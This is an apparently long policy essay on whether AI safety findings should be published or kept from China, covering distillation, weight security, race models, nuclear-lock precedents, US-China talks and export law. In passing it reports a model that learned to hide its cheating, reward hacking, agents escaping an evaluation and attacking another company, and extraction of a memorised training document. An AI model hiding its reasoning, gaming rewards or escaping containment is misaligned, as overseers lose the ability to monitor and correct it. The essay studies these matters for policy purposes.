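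The item on Anthropic's list of most interest to safety research is DeepSeek's use of Claude as a grader. DeepSeek prompted Claude to score answers against written criteria, and those scores could replace a reward model's in reinforcement learning. How Claude scores answers depends partly on Anthropic's alignment work. DeepSeek could benefit from that work without knowing how Anthropic had trained Claude, and a publication mandate would have made little difference to its ability to do so.

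Anthropic expects illicitly distilled copies to lose safeguards against misuse, which is plausible if a campaign collects millions of coding answers and very few refusals. But developers can choose which behaviour to distil, so one that wanted the refusals could collect those too. The campaigns Anthropic described mostly targeted capabilities.

Stopping distillation may also make safety research harder. The agencies advise companies to alter their answers to suspected distillers or quietly route those users to a weaker model, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). An outside researcher who sends thousands of similar prompts to test a model can look much like a distiller. If the company quietly switches models, that researcher will publish results about the wrong model.

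### What a product gives away

A released model can sometimes reveal private material used to train it. In late 2025 a user, Richard Weiss, got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about the character and values Anthropic wanted it to have. He ran the same request many times and kept the text on which the outputs agreed. Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, confirmed that the text was based on a real document the company had used in training. Anthropic had kept the document private, but the model had memorised much of it, and anyone with an account could extract that text. The company published a later version in January 2026.

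The document still didn't explain how Anthropic had used it in training or which parts made a difference. A rival would have had to find that out by experiment.

More often, outsiders can only watch what the model does. If a chatbot stops flattering its users, competitors learn that the problem can be solved, which may persuade them to spend money on it. They can then try different methods until their own model behaves the same way.

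Warnings are much harder for rivals to observe. From outside, the OpenAI model that learned to hide its cheating in 2025 would have looked better behaved. A competitor that copied the visible result might have repeated the mistake and thought it had succeeded. A finished product also shows no trace of failed methods or of tests on models that a company uses only internally. A mandate that covered such findings would give a rival information it couldn't get by using the product.

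### Independent discovery

A rival can also make the same discovery independently. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely used model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI kept the training method secret and hid the model's full reasoning from users, but disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning and that the model improved when it had longer to think. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well, and described its method in a paper. Moonshot published a similar method the same week.

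Mark Chen, a senior research executive at OpenAI, said that DeepSeek had independently found some of the ideas behind o1. The American agencies now say that DeepSeek also used outputs from American models to train R1, so this is not purely a case of independent discovery. But those outputs would not have shown DeepSeek how OpenAI had trained o1.

Independent discovery happens in safety research too. In 2025 two groups, one led by Daniel Tan and the other by Nevan Wichers, were working on the same counterintuitive remedy for the effects of reward hacking, which was to tell the model during training that it may cheat. They discovered the overlap only when both projects were well advanced, agreed on the name "inoculation prompting", and published together in October.

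Both groups belonged to the same fairly small community of Western safety researchers, who read the same papers and worry about the same problems. The coincidence is therefore weaker evidence of how long a Chinese laboratory would have needed. Chinese developers have a commercial reason to look for remedies for reward hacking. They have less reason to study whether a model would behave differently if it thought nobody was watching, so a finding on that subject might stay secret longer simply because fewer people are looking.

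### Why ideas are harder to guard than weights

Most work on security at AI companies has concentrated on model weights. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND identified 38 ways to steal them and defined five security levels. Each level should stop a more capable attacker:

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Approximate size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
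| SL2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operation by a leading state | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operation by a leading state | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

Nevo and colleagues thought that companies could not reach SL5 at the time and would need years, and help from national-security agencies, to do so. They recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely controlled systems, giving fewer people access, and monitoring those who still had it.

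Restricting access and outgoing traffic works for model weights because they are a large file that few people need to handle. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. If the company limits outgoing traffic to one megabyte a second, a thief needs about 11 and a half days to copy the file, and someone may notice. A 100-kilobyte research report would take a tenth of a second. The idea behind inoculation prompting fits in one sentence, so an employee can remember it without copying anything.

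Ideas are also useful only to people who know them. A company can keep model weights from most of its researchers and still let them run experiments through controlled software, but a safety team can't apply a finding it hasn't been told about. OpenAI has accepted some of this drawback. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the company had begun restricting which employees could learn about sensitive projects, and that during the development of o1, staff had to check that colleagues had clearance for the project before discussing it in shared offices. Applying the same rule to alignment research would keep findings from other American developers and from many of the company's own engineers.

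Developers' public claims about security are mostly modest. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protection for Claude Opus 4, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. It designed these measures mainly against criminals and other non-state attackers, and said they don't cover state programmes that specifically target the company. Google DeepMind's safety framework uses RAND's security levels to recommend stronger protection as models become more dangerous. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights, but doesn't set a security standard.

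The companies don't claim in these commitments that they could stop a top-priority operation by China, and the commitments cover ideas much less than weights. The escape of OpenAI's agents during the cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 was a failure to contain software, but companies rely on some of the same network controls to keep thieves out.

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, compared ways to raise security standards at AI companies, drawing on seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They expected government-enforced standards, with inspections and simulated attacks, to give the most protection and cost the industry the most. They expected industry certification to be cheaper but weaker. They ranked self-regulation with some government help last for security because protection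 would vary between companies. The current American arrangement is close to this last option. Anyone who opposes publication in order to keep findings from China therefore has reason to support enforceable security rules too, because secrecy offers much less protection without them.

### What the capability gap can show

Another way to judge secrecy is to measure how long followers take to match a test score after the best American model first reaches it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put this lag at about four months for open-weight and Chinese models in 2026. UK AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months for cyber tasks.

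American companies guard the methods that make models more capable at least as closely as their safety research, as Anthropic's publication policy illustrates. Yet rival states lag only a short time behind, which suggests that secrecy about those methods is not very effective and that competitors soon learn them or find substitutes.

A developer that matches the leading model's score after a short lag may have distilled that model, read open research or invented a different method, and the score doesn't show which. If the US official who spoke to Reuters is right that distillation explains most of the catching up, the short lag is little evidence either way on whether ideas leak, because distillation copies what a model can do but not why it can do it.

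The lag also measures capability rather than safety knowledge. A Chinese model may match an American one at programming four months later even if its developer knows nothing about the American company's unpublished research on deception. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more readily than American models did, which shows that safeguards can trail even in a strong model. Z.ai may not have known how to prevent this, or it may not have tried very hard. To measure the lag in safety knowledge, researchers would need to know when an American laboratory privately made a finding and when a Chinese one learned of it or rediscovered it, and outsiders rarely know either date.

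### How much is a delay worth?

Supporters of secrecy can accept all of this and reply that even a temporary secret can be useful. If a method will matter most over the next year, keeping it from a rival for eight months may be enough.

A simple model helps to show what publication would cost. Suppose each channel has a constant chance of delivering the finding to the rival in any month, and the channels are independent of one another. If their monthly rates are *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on, and *r* is their sum, the finding stays secret for 1/*r* months on average. Publishing it after *d* months shortens that secrecy by an average of

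e^(−*rd*) / *r* months

because e^(−*rd*) is the chance that the finding is still secret when the company publishes.

In an invented example, a rival state would take an average of 24 months to reach a finding through independent discovery alone, 36 months through espionage alone, and 36 months through hiring alone. With all three channels open, the secret would last about 10 months on average. Immediate publication would remove all 10 months of expected secrecy, while publication after six months would remove slightly less than six, since the rival would often have the finding by then. Perfect security against spies would extend the average from 10 months to only about 14, because the rival could still hire people or make the discovery itself.

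The rival lacks one method for 10 months, but it doesn't fall 10 months behind in AI as a whole. Lacking that method may make a large difference or hardly any.

The model also assumes that a leak reveals everything a paper would. Supporters of secrecy have a stronger point here. A rival may hear a rumour that giving an AI system permission to cheat somehow makes it behave better. A good paper would add the exact wording, the code, the size of the effect and the ablations (experiments that remove one part of a method at a time to see which parts matter). Without these details, a laboratory may spend weeks on versions that don't work, or try one bad version and give up.

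The secrecy around o1 held back weaker groups more than it held back DeepSeek, the Chinese company that American officials worry about most. DeepSeek, with hundreds of talented engineers and a large computing cluster, took about four months after o1's release to produce a comparable model, R1. After DeepSeek published its method, researchers at Berkeley reproduced the central effect in a very small model within days, for about $30 of computing. They tested it only on simple number puzzles, which is far from rebuilding R1, but they had nothing like DeepSeek's resources.

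## When does it help a country if its rival has its safety knowledge?

The national-security objection rests on the assumption that a country gains from every month it keeps a finding secret. That makes sense for a chip design, because Americans lose nothing when a rival's chips are worse, but less sense for a safety method, because a rival's unsafe AI system can harm people far outside the rival's borders.

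### The case for sharing

In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government said nothing for two days, until workers at a Swedish power station detected the radioactivity. Three years later, nuclear operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators to exchange lessons from accidents and review each other's plants. AI accidents could cross borders more easily than fallout. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the computers of another company, Hugging Face, over the internet, and agents escaping from a laboratory in Hangzhou could reach American computers the same way.

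Another argument is that outsiders find mistakes. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that developers can fool themselves more easily about safety than about capability. People soon notice when a model can't do a task, but a model with a hidden flaw may work well for months. Outside critics should therefore help safety research more than capability research. For example, in 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine methods for defending image classifiers against deceptive images, all from papers that a leading conference had just accepted. They completely defeated six and partly defeated a seventh. If the inventors had kept these defences secret, they might have gone on believing that they worked.

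Sharing also makes safeguards easier to adopt. A developer might install a safeguard it can copy in a week but go without one that would take six months to invent. This matters most for companies with small safety teams, including most Chinese developers and quite a few Western ones.

Finally, governments can't agree on limits that neither knows how to check. In the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, American and Soviet scientists measured the power of nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. In 1974 their governments had signed a treaty limiting the size of such tests, but it did not enter into force until 1990, after they had agreed on how to measure them. Bucknall and colleagues argue that a verified AI agreement would similarly depend on tools that both sides trust, and that each side is more likely to trust tools it helped to build. This argument supports sharing test methods,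 but it gives little reason to publish training methods.

### Bostrom's distinction

Bostrom, often cited as a critic of openness, mostly criticizes publishing the science and source code behind powerful AI. If everyone has the same algorithms, the leading developers will be closer together, and the leader may be unable to pause without losing its place. Bostrom imagines a safeguard that takes six months to design and test once the rest of the system is finished. A developer with a year's lead can take that time and stay ahead, but one with a month's lead probably can't. The same applies to a safeguard that makes a system run much more slowly.

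He called openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", provided it doesn't reveal too much about other things. He also favoured openness about a developer's values and goals, since competitors who expect to share in the benefits have less reason to cut corners. He was less sure about openness about capabilities, because it helps society prepare but may intensify a race.

Bostrom's distinction doesn't settle which findings to publish, because the proviso about safety techniques is the capability-spillover objection. The distinction works well for a warning that a test is unreliable but badly for RLHF, since developers learned from the same paper how to make models follow instructions and how to make them easier to sell.

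He also thought that a developer's voluntary decision to be more open would probably speed up research, but that the effect of a general rule was uncertain, because companies invest less in ideas that competitors can take for free. A publication mandate could therefore reduce the amount of safety research that companies do. The danger is smaller for research that a company needs in order to sell its own product, such as a fix for reward hacking, than for research on distant risks, which brings in little revenue even when it stays secret.

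Bostrom also warned that AI systems built from the same template could share the same flaw. If every developer in both countries relied on one published method, an unforeseen failure could affect them all at once. But many people would also try to break a method so widely used.

### Locks for nuclear weapons

Supporters of sharing most often cite the precedent of the permissive action link (PAL), a lock that prevents anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without the right code. In December 1960 members of Congress toured NATO bases in Europe and found that a lone American sentry was sometimes the only barrier between allied crews and American bombs. Weapons engineers proposed a coded lock, and in June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe.

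The United States wanted the Soviet Union to have such locks on its nuclear weapons too, since an unauthorised Soviet launch would have killed Americans. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the American precautions in a public speech. Sharing the basic idea carried little risk because the early devices were essentially combination locks, and Soviet engineers could build their own without learning how an American warhead worked.

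American officials later considered helping China with PALs in the 1990s and Pakistan after the attacks of September 2001, but decided against it both times. By then designers had made the locks much more sophisticated and built them deep into the weapon, so a useful explanation would have revealed sensitive details of the warhead. American lawyers also worried that helping Pakistan might violate the treaty that bars nuclear powers from helping others acquire nuclear weapons, and Pakistani officials suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden off switch. According to RAND, some American policymakers also feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if it had better control over them, which could have increased the overall risk.

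Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, compared these cases in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). He argues that sharing sometimes fails because of the complexity of the technology, not only because of a lack of political will. A government can pass on a simple device by describing it, but a complex one also requires tacit knowledge, the practical skill that engineers learn on the job and find hard to write down. Passing that on takes long contact between specialists who trust one another. In the 1990s American and Russian weapons scientists had such contact and worked together in Russian laboratories to improve how Russia guarded and counted its nuclear material. American scientists had much weaker ties to their Chinese and Pakistani counterparts.

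PALs had two useful properties, which don't always go together. The early locks were easy to explain, and explaining them revealed little about the bomb. Alignment methods can have one property without the other. These are rough judgements for some of the methods discussed earlier:

| Finding | Can a reader use it from a description? | Does it help build a more capable or saleable model? |
|---|---|---|
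| Warning that punishing suspicious reasoning teaches a model to hide it | Yes | Very little |
| Telling a model during training that cheating is acceptable | Yes | Somewhat, by making it more reliable |
| Constitutional AI | Mostly, with some practice | Yes |
| Classifiers that block questions about weapons | Partly, since they need good training examples | No, but the examples may be sensitive |
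| Supervision of tasks too hard for people to judge | Partly | Probably a lot |

The warning in the first row is the closest match to an early PAL. Constitutional AI is easy to describe but isn't separate from the product, so the precedent is a weaker argument for publishing it. The weapons classifiers resemble a later PAL, because a company can publish the general design, but another developer would get the full benefit only if the company also handed over examples of dangerous questions.

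A publication mandate works best for spreading simple findings. Sharing complex ones would often require American engineers to spend months working with Chinese engineers, which opponents would object to much more than a published paper. Some of the necessary relationships already exist. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate on AI more than researchers from any other two countries, and that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the main source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers. Most American safety papers still have no foreign co-author.

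### What the race models assume

Economists and political scientists have tried to work out mathematically when a race to build powerful AI becomes dangerous. The best-known model is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates that model and builds on it to examine whether a promise to share enormous AI profits would reduce the danger.

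In the model, each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its system causes no disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

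Suppose there are two teams, each knows how capable the other is, and the leader is ahead by *Δ*. The follower can win only if its safety is lower than the leader's by more than *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can get almost *s* − *Δ* by overtaking and (1 − *e*) × *s* by staying behind. It will stay behind as long as the second amount is at least as large, so the leader can safely choose

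*s* = *Δ* / *e*

up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader chooses safety of 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75%. If published capability research halves the lead, the chance of disaster rises to 87.5%. This is Bostrom's worry about tight races in numerical form.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that the danger generally increases with more teams and with greater enmity between them. They also found that it can increase when teams know more about capabilities, including their own, because a team that discovers it is slightly behind may cut its safety to catch up.

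The original model doesn't include the publication of a safety method, but it is easy to add. Suppose a new method halves the amount by which safety slows a team down. Keeping the lead at 0.2 and enmity at 0.8, the same reasoning gives these results:

| Who has the method | Safety chosen by the leader | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Neither team | 0.25 | 75% |
| Both teams | 0.50 | 50% |
| The leader only | 0.67 | 33% |
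| The follower only | 0.22 | 78% |

Sharing a safety method is much better than nobody having it. However, if the leader invents the method, the world is safest when the leader keeps it to itself. A follower without the method can catch up only by giving up more of its safety, so it is less tempted to try, and the leader can be more cautious. If the follower invents the method, publishing it reduces the chance of disaster from 78% to 50%.

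A country deciding today whether to publish a safety method doesn't know who will be ahead when the most dangerous systems arrive. With these numbers, publishing reduces the chance of disaster if the rival has more than a 37.5% chance of being ahead. An American confident of a lasting lead would therefore keep the method secret, while one who thinks China has an even chance of being ahead would publish it.

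That result depends on the assumption that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. But a developer in second or tenth place can also lose control of an agent, and a published method could help prevent that. The case for publication is therefore stronger when an ordinary frontier model could cause the feared accident than when only the first extremely powerful system could.

Other models suggest that the outcome depends on what the rivals are racing towards and what they can see. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises recent work by Fudenberg and Koh, who study two firms that repeatedly choose how fast to advance while facing a common risk of disaster. The firms find it harder to keep to a moderate pace when capabilities are hidden, presumably because neither can tell whether the other is doing the same. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that information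 made matters worse, but the teams in their model race only once and so cannot reward restraint. Candid capability reports could therefore help two countries that are trying to slow down together but harm two that are not.

Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager examined a different kind of sharing in *The IAEA Solution* (2022), named after the International Atomic Energy Agency. In their model, the leader offers its technology to a competitor that agrees to stop racing. The bargain resembles the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that give up nuclear weapons can get help with nuclear power. Both sides can end up better off because the competitor gets some of the technology's benefits without taking dangerous shortcuts. A country that mandates publication gives up this bargaining position, since it can't trade what is already public. But a bargain isn't always necessary, as the United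 States got what it wanted from the Soviet Union in the case of PALs just by explaining the idea.

Experiments can test some of these models' assumptions about behaviour. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. If governments behave similarly, a country that widens its lead by keeping secrets may lead its rival to take more risks. A laboratory game is weak evidence about governments, though, because the players have very little at stake.

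### Safer systems may see more use

A safety improvement can also change how much risk people choose to take. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had responded to seat belts and other compulsory safety features by driving more dangerously, which cancelled out the lives saved. Later research has mostly been more favorable to seat belts. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) found that wearing them reduced deaths among people in cars and had no significant effect on deaths among pedestrians and cyclists.

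Trager, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Stafford and colleagues have applied the idea to AI races. In their model, competitors divide their resources between safety and performance, and a more powerful system is harder to make safe. A discovery that reduces the resources needed for safety also lets each competitor build a more powerful system without increasing the risk. Competition encourages them to do so, which can offset some or even all of the gain in safety. Fudenberg and Koh's result is consistent with this, because in their model the race continues when the risk of disaster is low and stops when it is high.

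An invented example shows how large the response would have to be. Suppose each Chinese deployment of an AI system has a 10% chance of causing a serious accident, and an American finding halves this to 5%. If China then deploys *n* times as many systems, and accidents happen independently, the chance of at least one accident for each original deployment is

1 − 0.95^*n*

| Deployments compared with before | Chance of an accident |
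|---|---|
| The same number | 5.0% |
| 1.5 times as many | 7.4% |
| 2.05 times as many | 10.0% |
| 3 times as many | 14.3% |

The benefit disappears when the number of deployments reaches about 2.05 times its original level, or closer to twice if accidents are rarer to begin with. China could therefore expand its use of AI by half and everyone would still be safer than before.

China might put the more reliable systems in charge of more important things, as well as deploying more of them. If the finding halved each system's accident rate, but China deployed 1.5 times as many systems and each accident did 1.5 times as much damage, the expected damage would be 12.5% higher than without the finding. American officials had the same worry about Pakistan's nuclear weapons. The worry applies most strongly to military command systems and hardly at all to a finding that stops chatbots from inventing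 legal cases.

How far China would expand its use of AI depends on whether distrust is what limits deployment now. There is little public evidence of how cautious Chinese commanders are.

### Would a rival use what it was given?

Some opponents argue that Chinese companies would use whatever safety research improved their products and ignore the rest, so Americans would face the disadvantages of publishing without getting the extra safety. The record partly supports this, since Chinese companies adopted RLHF quickly and were slower to publish safety tests.

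China's record with other dangerous technologies is more encouraging. Ding told Schmidt Sciences, which funds his research, that China has a "remarkable safety record" in civil aviation and nuclear power and often leads the world on measures of safety. Shared knowledge probably contributed. Chinese airlines had a series of fatal crashes in the early 1990s. In *China Airborne* (2012), James Fallows credits much of the improvement since then to Chinese regulators and airlines working with Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration. Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory and took part in some of the US-China nuclear cooperation, recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) that China came late to nuclear science, nuclear power and nuclear security and was "eager to learn".

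Aviation is a favourable case, however, because crashes are public, and an airline with a poor safety record loses passengers and may lose permission to land in other countries. An AI company may lose nothing for years if its model behaves worse in situations that appear unmonitored. Chinese developers are therefore more likely to adopt a safety method if it prevents visible failures or if a regulator requires it. Their government has made companies meet detailed standards on political content, so it could presumably do the same for other risks if it wanted to.

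The objection that Chinese developers would ignore a published safety method also weakens the case against mandatory publication. An ignored method does nothing for American safety, but it gives China no advantage either. The United States is worse off if a rival uses a finding for capability and not for safety, which can happen only if the finding is useful for both. There is little of this risk in publishing a warning that a test is unreliable, or in publishing a classifier that makes a model more expensive to run.

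### The US–China dialogue

In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to talk directly about some of these risks. Their officials had already met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement grew out of trade negotiations, at which the two teams had "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges", according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

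President Trump and Xi reached the agreement at the White House a few days later. It created a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence", and a separate channel for communicating about AI incidents. The next exchange was due by November, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said US-China talks on AI could cover autonomous agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. Both governments have reason to fear these risks, whichever is ahead. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman welcomed the talks but said the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI.

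On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. A week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out.

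After the two presidents met in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That goes further than the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons. It is unclear whether the new dialogue had held its own session by the end of November.

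Neither government has publicly offered the other a training method, a safeguard design or an unpublished test result. The nearest thing would be an exchange of testing practices, which Bessent described in November only as something he expected. The agenda is close to RAND's January 2025 advice that the United States concentrate on less technical subjects such as risk management and incident reporting. RAND thought Americans could learn something too, because all three of China's AI regulations at the time required companies to report incidents.

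Even a successful dialogue would do only part of what publication does. Officials can warn each other about an escaped agent within hours, long before anyone could write a paper, and they can discuss weapons tests that neither side would want to make public. But outside researchers can't check findings that governments share confidentially, and those findings may never reach the engineers who could use them.

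## Could the findings be classified or export-controlled instead?

A restricted channel inside the United States could reach more engineers than confidential talks between governments, because approved researchers could read a safety finding while Chinese developers could not. American law already has several systems for restricting technical knowledge, but they are poorly suited to safety research. The best-known calls for secrecy at AI companies are mostly about protecting things other than safety findings.

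### What the proposals would restrict

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had warned OpenAI's board about Chinese espionage, made the best-known case for secrecy after he left the company. In *Lock Down the Labs* (2024), a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argues for protecting model weights and "algorithmic secrets", the technical breakthroughs needed to build AGI. He wants researchers to have security clearances, work in rooms built for handling secrets and know only what their own work requires. He also wants data centres to have no connection to outside networks.

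His plan would restrict many safety findings, although he does not ask the government to restrict them specifically. All research staff would work in the secure rooms, so an alignment researcher would presumably need permission to take a result out. An alignment method used to train a company's best model could also count as an algorithmic secret.

Arnold's proposal comes closer to covering safety research. He was replying to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had proposed a law requiring developers to disclose their safety evaluations and their plans for reducing risk. Arnold would make the rules depend on how dangerous a model is. Developers of intermediate-risk models would have to disclose safety information, but the state would enforce secrecy for weights and for new algorithms and architectures. For high-risk models, he wants a new classification system that would make state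 secrets of the models and "the methods to build them". Alignment methods such as Constitutional AI are methods for building a model, so this tier would cover them unless the law exempted them.

Proposals from 2026 focus more on companies' staff and security than on their findings. A June memorandum on AI in national security offers willing companies partnerships to protect advanced AI, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, wants mandatory background checks and perhaps hiring limits like those in the defence industry, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. In *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, Khawam and Schnabel (2026) favour vetting people by risk, so that companies can keep recruiting abroad.

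Amy Kremer, who chairs the advocacy group Humans First, argues more broadly in Mint's *AI national security threat* that a rival can gain just by finding out what a company is working on and who its partners are. That reasoning could apply to a risk report, although she was calling for scrutiny of foreign employees.

### Classifying a company's discovery

An invented example helps show what each law would do. Ten researchers at an AI company in California find a pattern of activity inside the company's newest model that appears just before the model deceives a user. Their method also works on other companies' models. Seven of the researchers are American citizens. The other three are a Chinese citizen and a British citizen on work visas, and an Indian citizen with a green card (permanent residence). The company paid for all the work.

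*Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the main rules on classified information. It lets the US government classify information only if the government owns, controls or produced it, or had somebody produce it on its behalf. The team's result meets none of these conditions, so no official can classify it under the order, however useful it would be to China.

The answer could change if the Defense Department had paid for the research under a contract, or if CAISI had made the same discovery in its own tests. An official with authority to classify information would then decide whether to classify the result. To classify it, the official would have to describe the damage disclosure could do and show that the result belonged to one of eight categories, including scientific matters relating to national security and the vulnerabilities of important systems.

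The order tells officials not to classify information when they have significant doubt about the need. It also bars them from classifying basic research that has no clear relation to national security, and from using classification to restrain competition or spare an organisation embarrassment. An official could probably justify classifying a way to defeat the monitor on a military AI system. Classifying a general method for detecting deception would be harder to justify.

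The National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health fund research but have no officials who can classify new information as Secret or Top Secret, according to Donovan (2026) in *Protecting America's S&T Ecosystem*. They have to refer a worrying result to another agency, and Donovan, who used to work on research security at the White House, has heard that such referrals almost never happen. He wants the government to identify sensitive research more clearly and classify it where necessary. He thinks it makes no sense to leave information in the open and expect it to stay out of China's reach.

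### Nuclear secrets and patents

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 goes further than the executive order because it makes no exception for private work. It creates a category called Restricted Data, which covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of the material that fuels them, and the use of that material to produce energy. Such information is "born secret", meaning that it is secret from the moment someone creates it, unless the government has removed it from the category. The government reads the Act as covering even a new bomb design that an engineer works out at home.

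The act doesn't cover AI. It might apply to the team's result, but only because of information the researchers had extracted from the model, such as details of a nuclear weapon.

Congress could write a similar law for AI, but it would struggle to define what the law covers. A physicist can usually tell whether a calculation concerns a bomb, but a method for detecting deception concerns every large language model, so a definition broad enough to include it would cover much of the field. Researchers would also have to treat each new result as secret before anyone had judged whether it was dangerous, so they couldn't ask outside colleagues to help judge it.

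The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also covers private work, but only when somebody applies for a patent. The Patent Office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the Patent Office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. An order lasts up to a year, but the office can renew it repeatedly. More than 5,000 orders have been in force in recent years. The inventor can claim compensation. Anyone who knowingly breaks an order risks up to two years in prison.

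The company in the example can avoid a secrecy order by not applying for a patent. It might not be able to patent the pattern anyway, since American law doesn't allow patents on natural phenomena or abstract ideas, though it might be able to patent a tool that detects the pattern. A company that wants to keep a training method from competitors can protect it as a trade secret, which doesn't require an application.

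### Why publication can end export control

The Export Administration Regulations could apply to the findings while they are still private. Under these regulations, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires licences for exports of goods, software and technical knowledge, mainly those with both civilian and military uses. Sharing knowledge within the country can also count as an export. According to Stony Brook University's *Export Administration Regulations (EAR)*, a company "releases" controlled technology when it discusses the technology with a foreign person or lets that person inspect something that reveals it, in the United States or abroad. Lawyers call a release inside the United States a "deemed export".

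A green-card holder is not a foreign person under these rules. If BIS controlled the result, the team could still show it to its Indian member without a licence, but might need licences to show it to its British and Chinese members.

However, the regulations exclude published information. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* explain that, except for encryption software, anyone can share it without a licence. The regulations also exclude "fundamental research", which means research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national-security reasons (BIS, *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*).

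Companies can do fundamental research too, so a company team that is free to publish can work with foreign colleagues from the beginning. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, it can also send a draft to foreign co-authors, journal reviewers and conference organisers. The separate rules on arms exports, however, recognise fundamental research only at American universities, according to the University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs*.

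The regulations can apply to a result that the company keeps private, so a method might need a licence until the company puts it on a website that Chinese engineers can read. The rule makes more sense as a recognition that the government can't control how people use what is already public, though it seems perverse if the aim is to keep knowledge from China.

The company probably wouldn't need a licence to share the result with most foreign colleagues, even if it didn't publish it. Most licence requirements apply to items on a control list, which had no entry for interpretability or alignment methods in late 2026. BIS could add one, or write to a single company to say that it needs a licence.

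### What Commerce has tried to control

The government has used both approaches on AI models. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models anywhere in the world, as Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes. The rule covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations and excluded models whose weights were already public. Officials were worried about biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and mass surveillance, according to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*.

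The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but it left the text in place for another 18 months. According to Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models*, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded in May 2026 that this announcement was itself a rule and should have gone to Congress.

BIS finally repealed the January 2025 rule when a new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the change removed the control on model weights. The new rule instead requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre that gives companies headquartered in China remote access to more than a set amount of computing power. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote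 Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule does not limit the publication of safety research. The controls China proposed in October go further in this respect, because they include some training technology.

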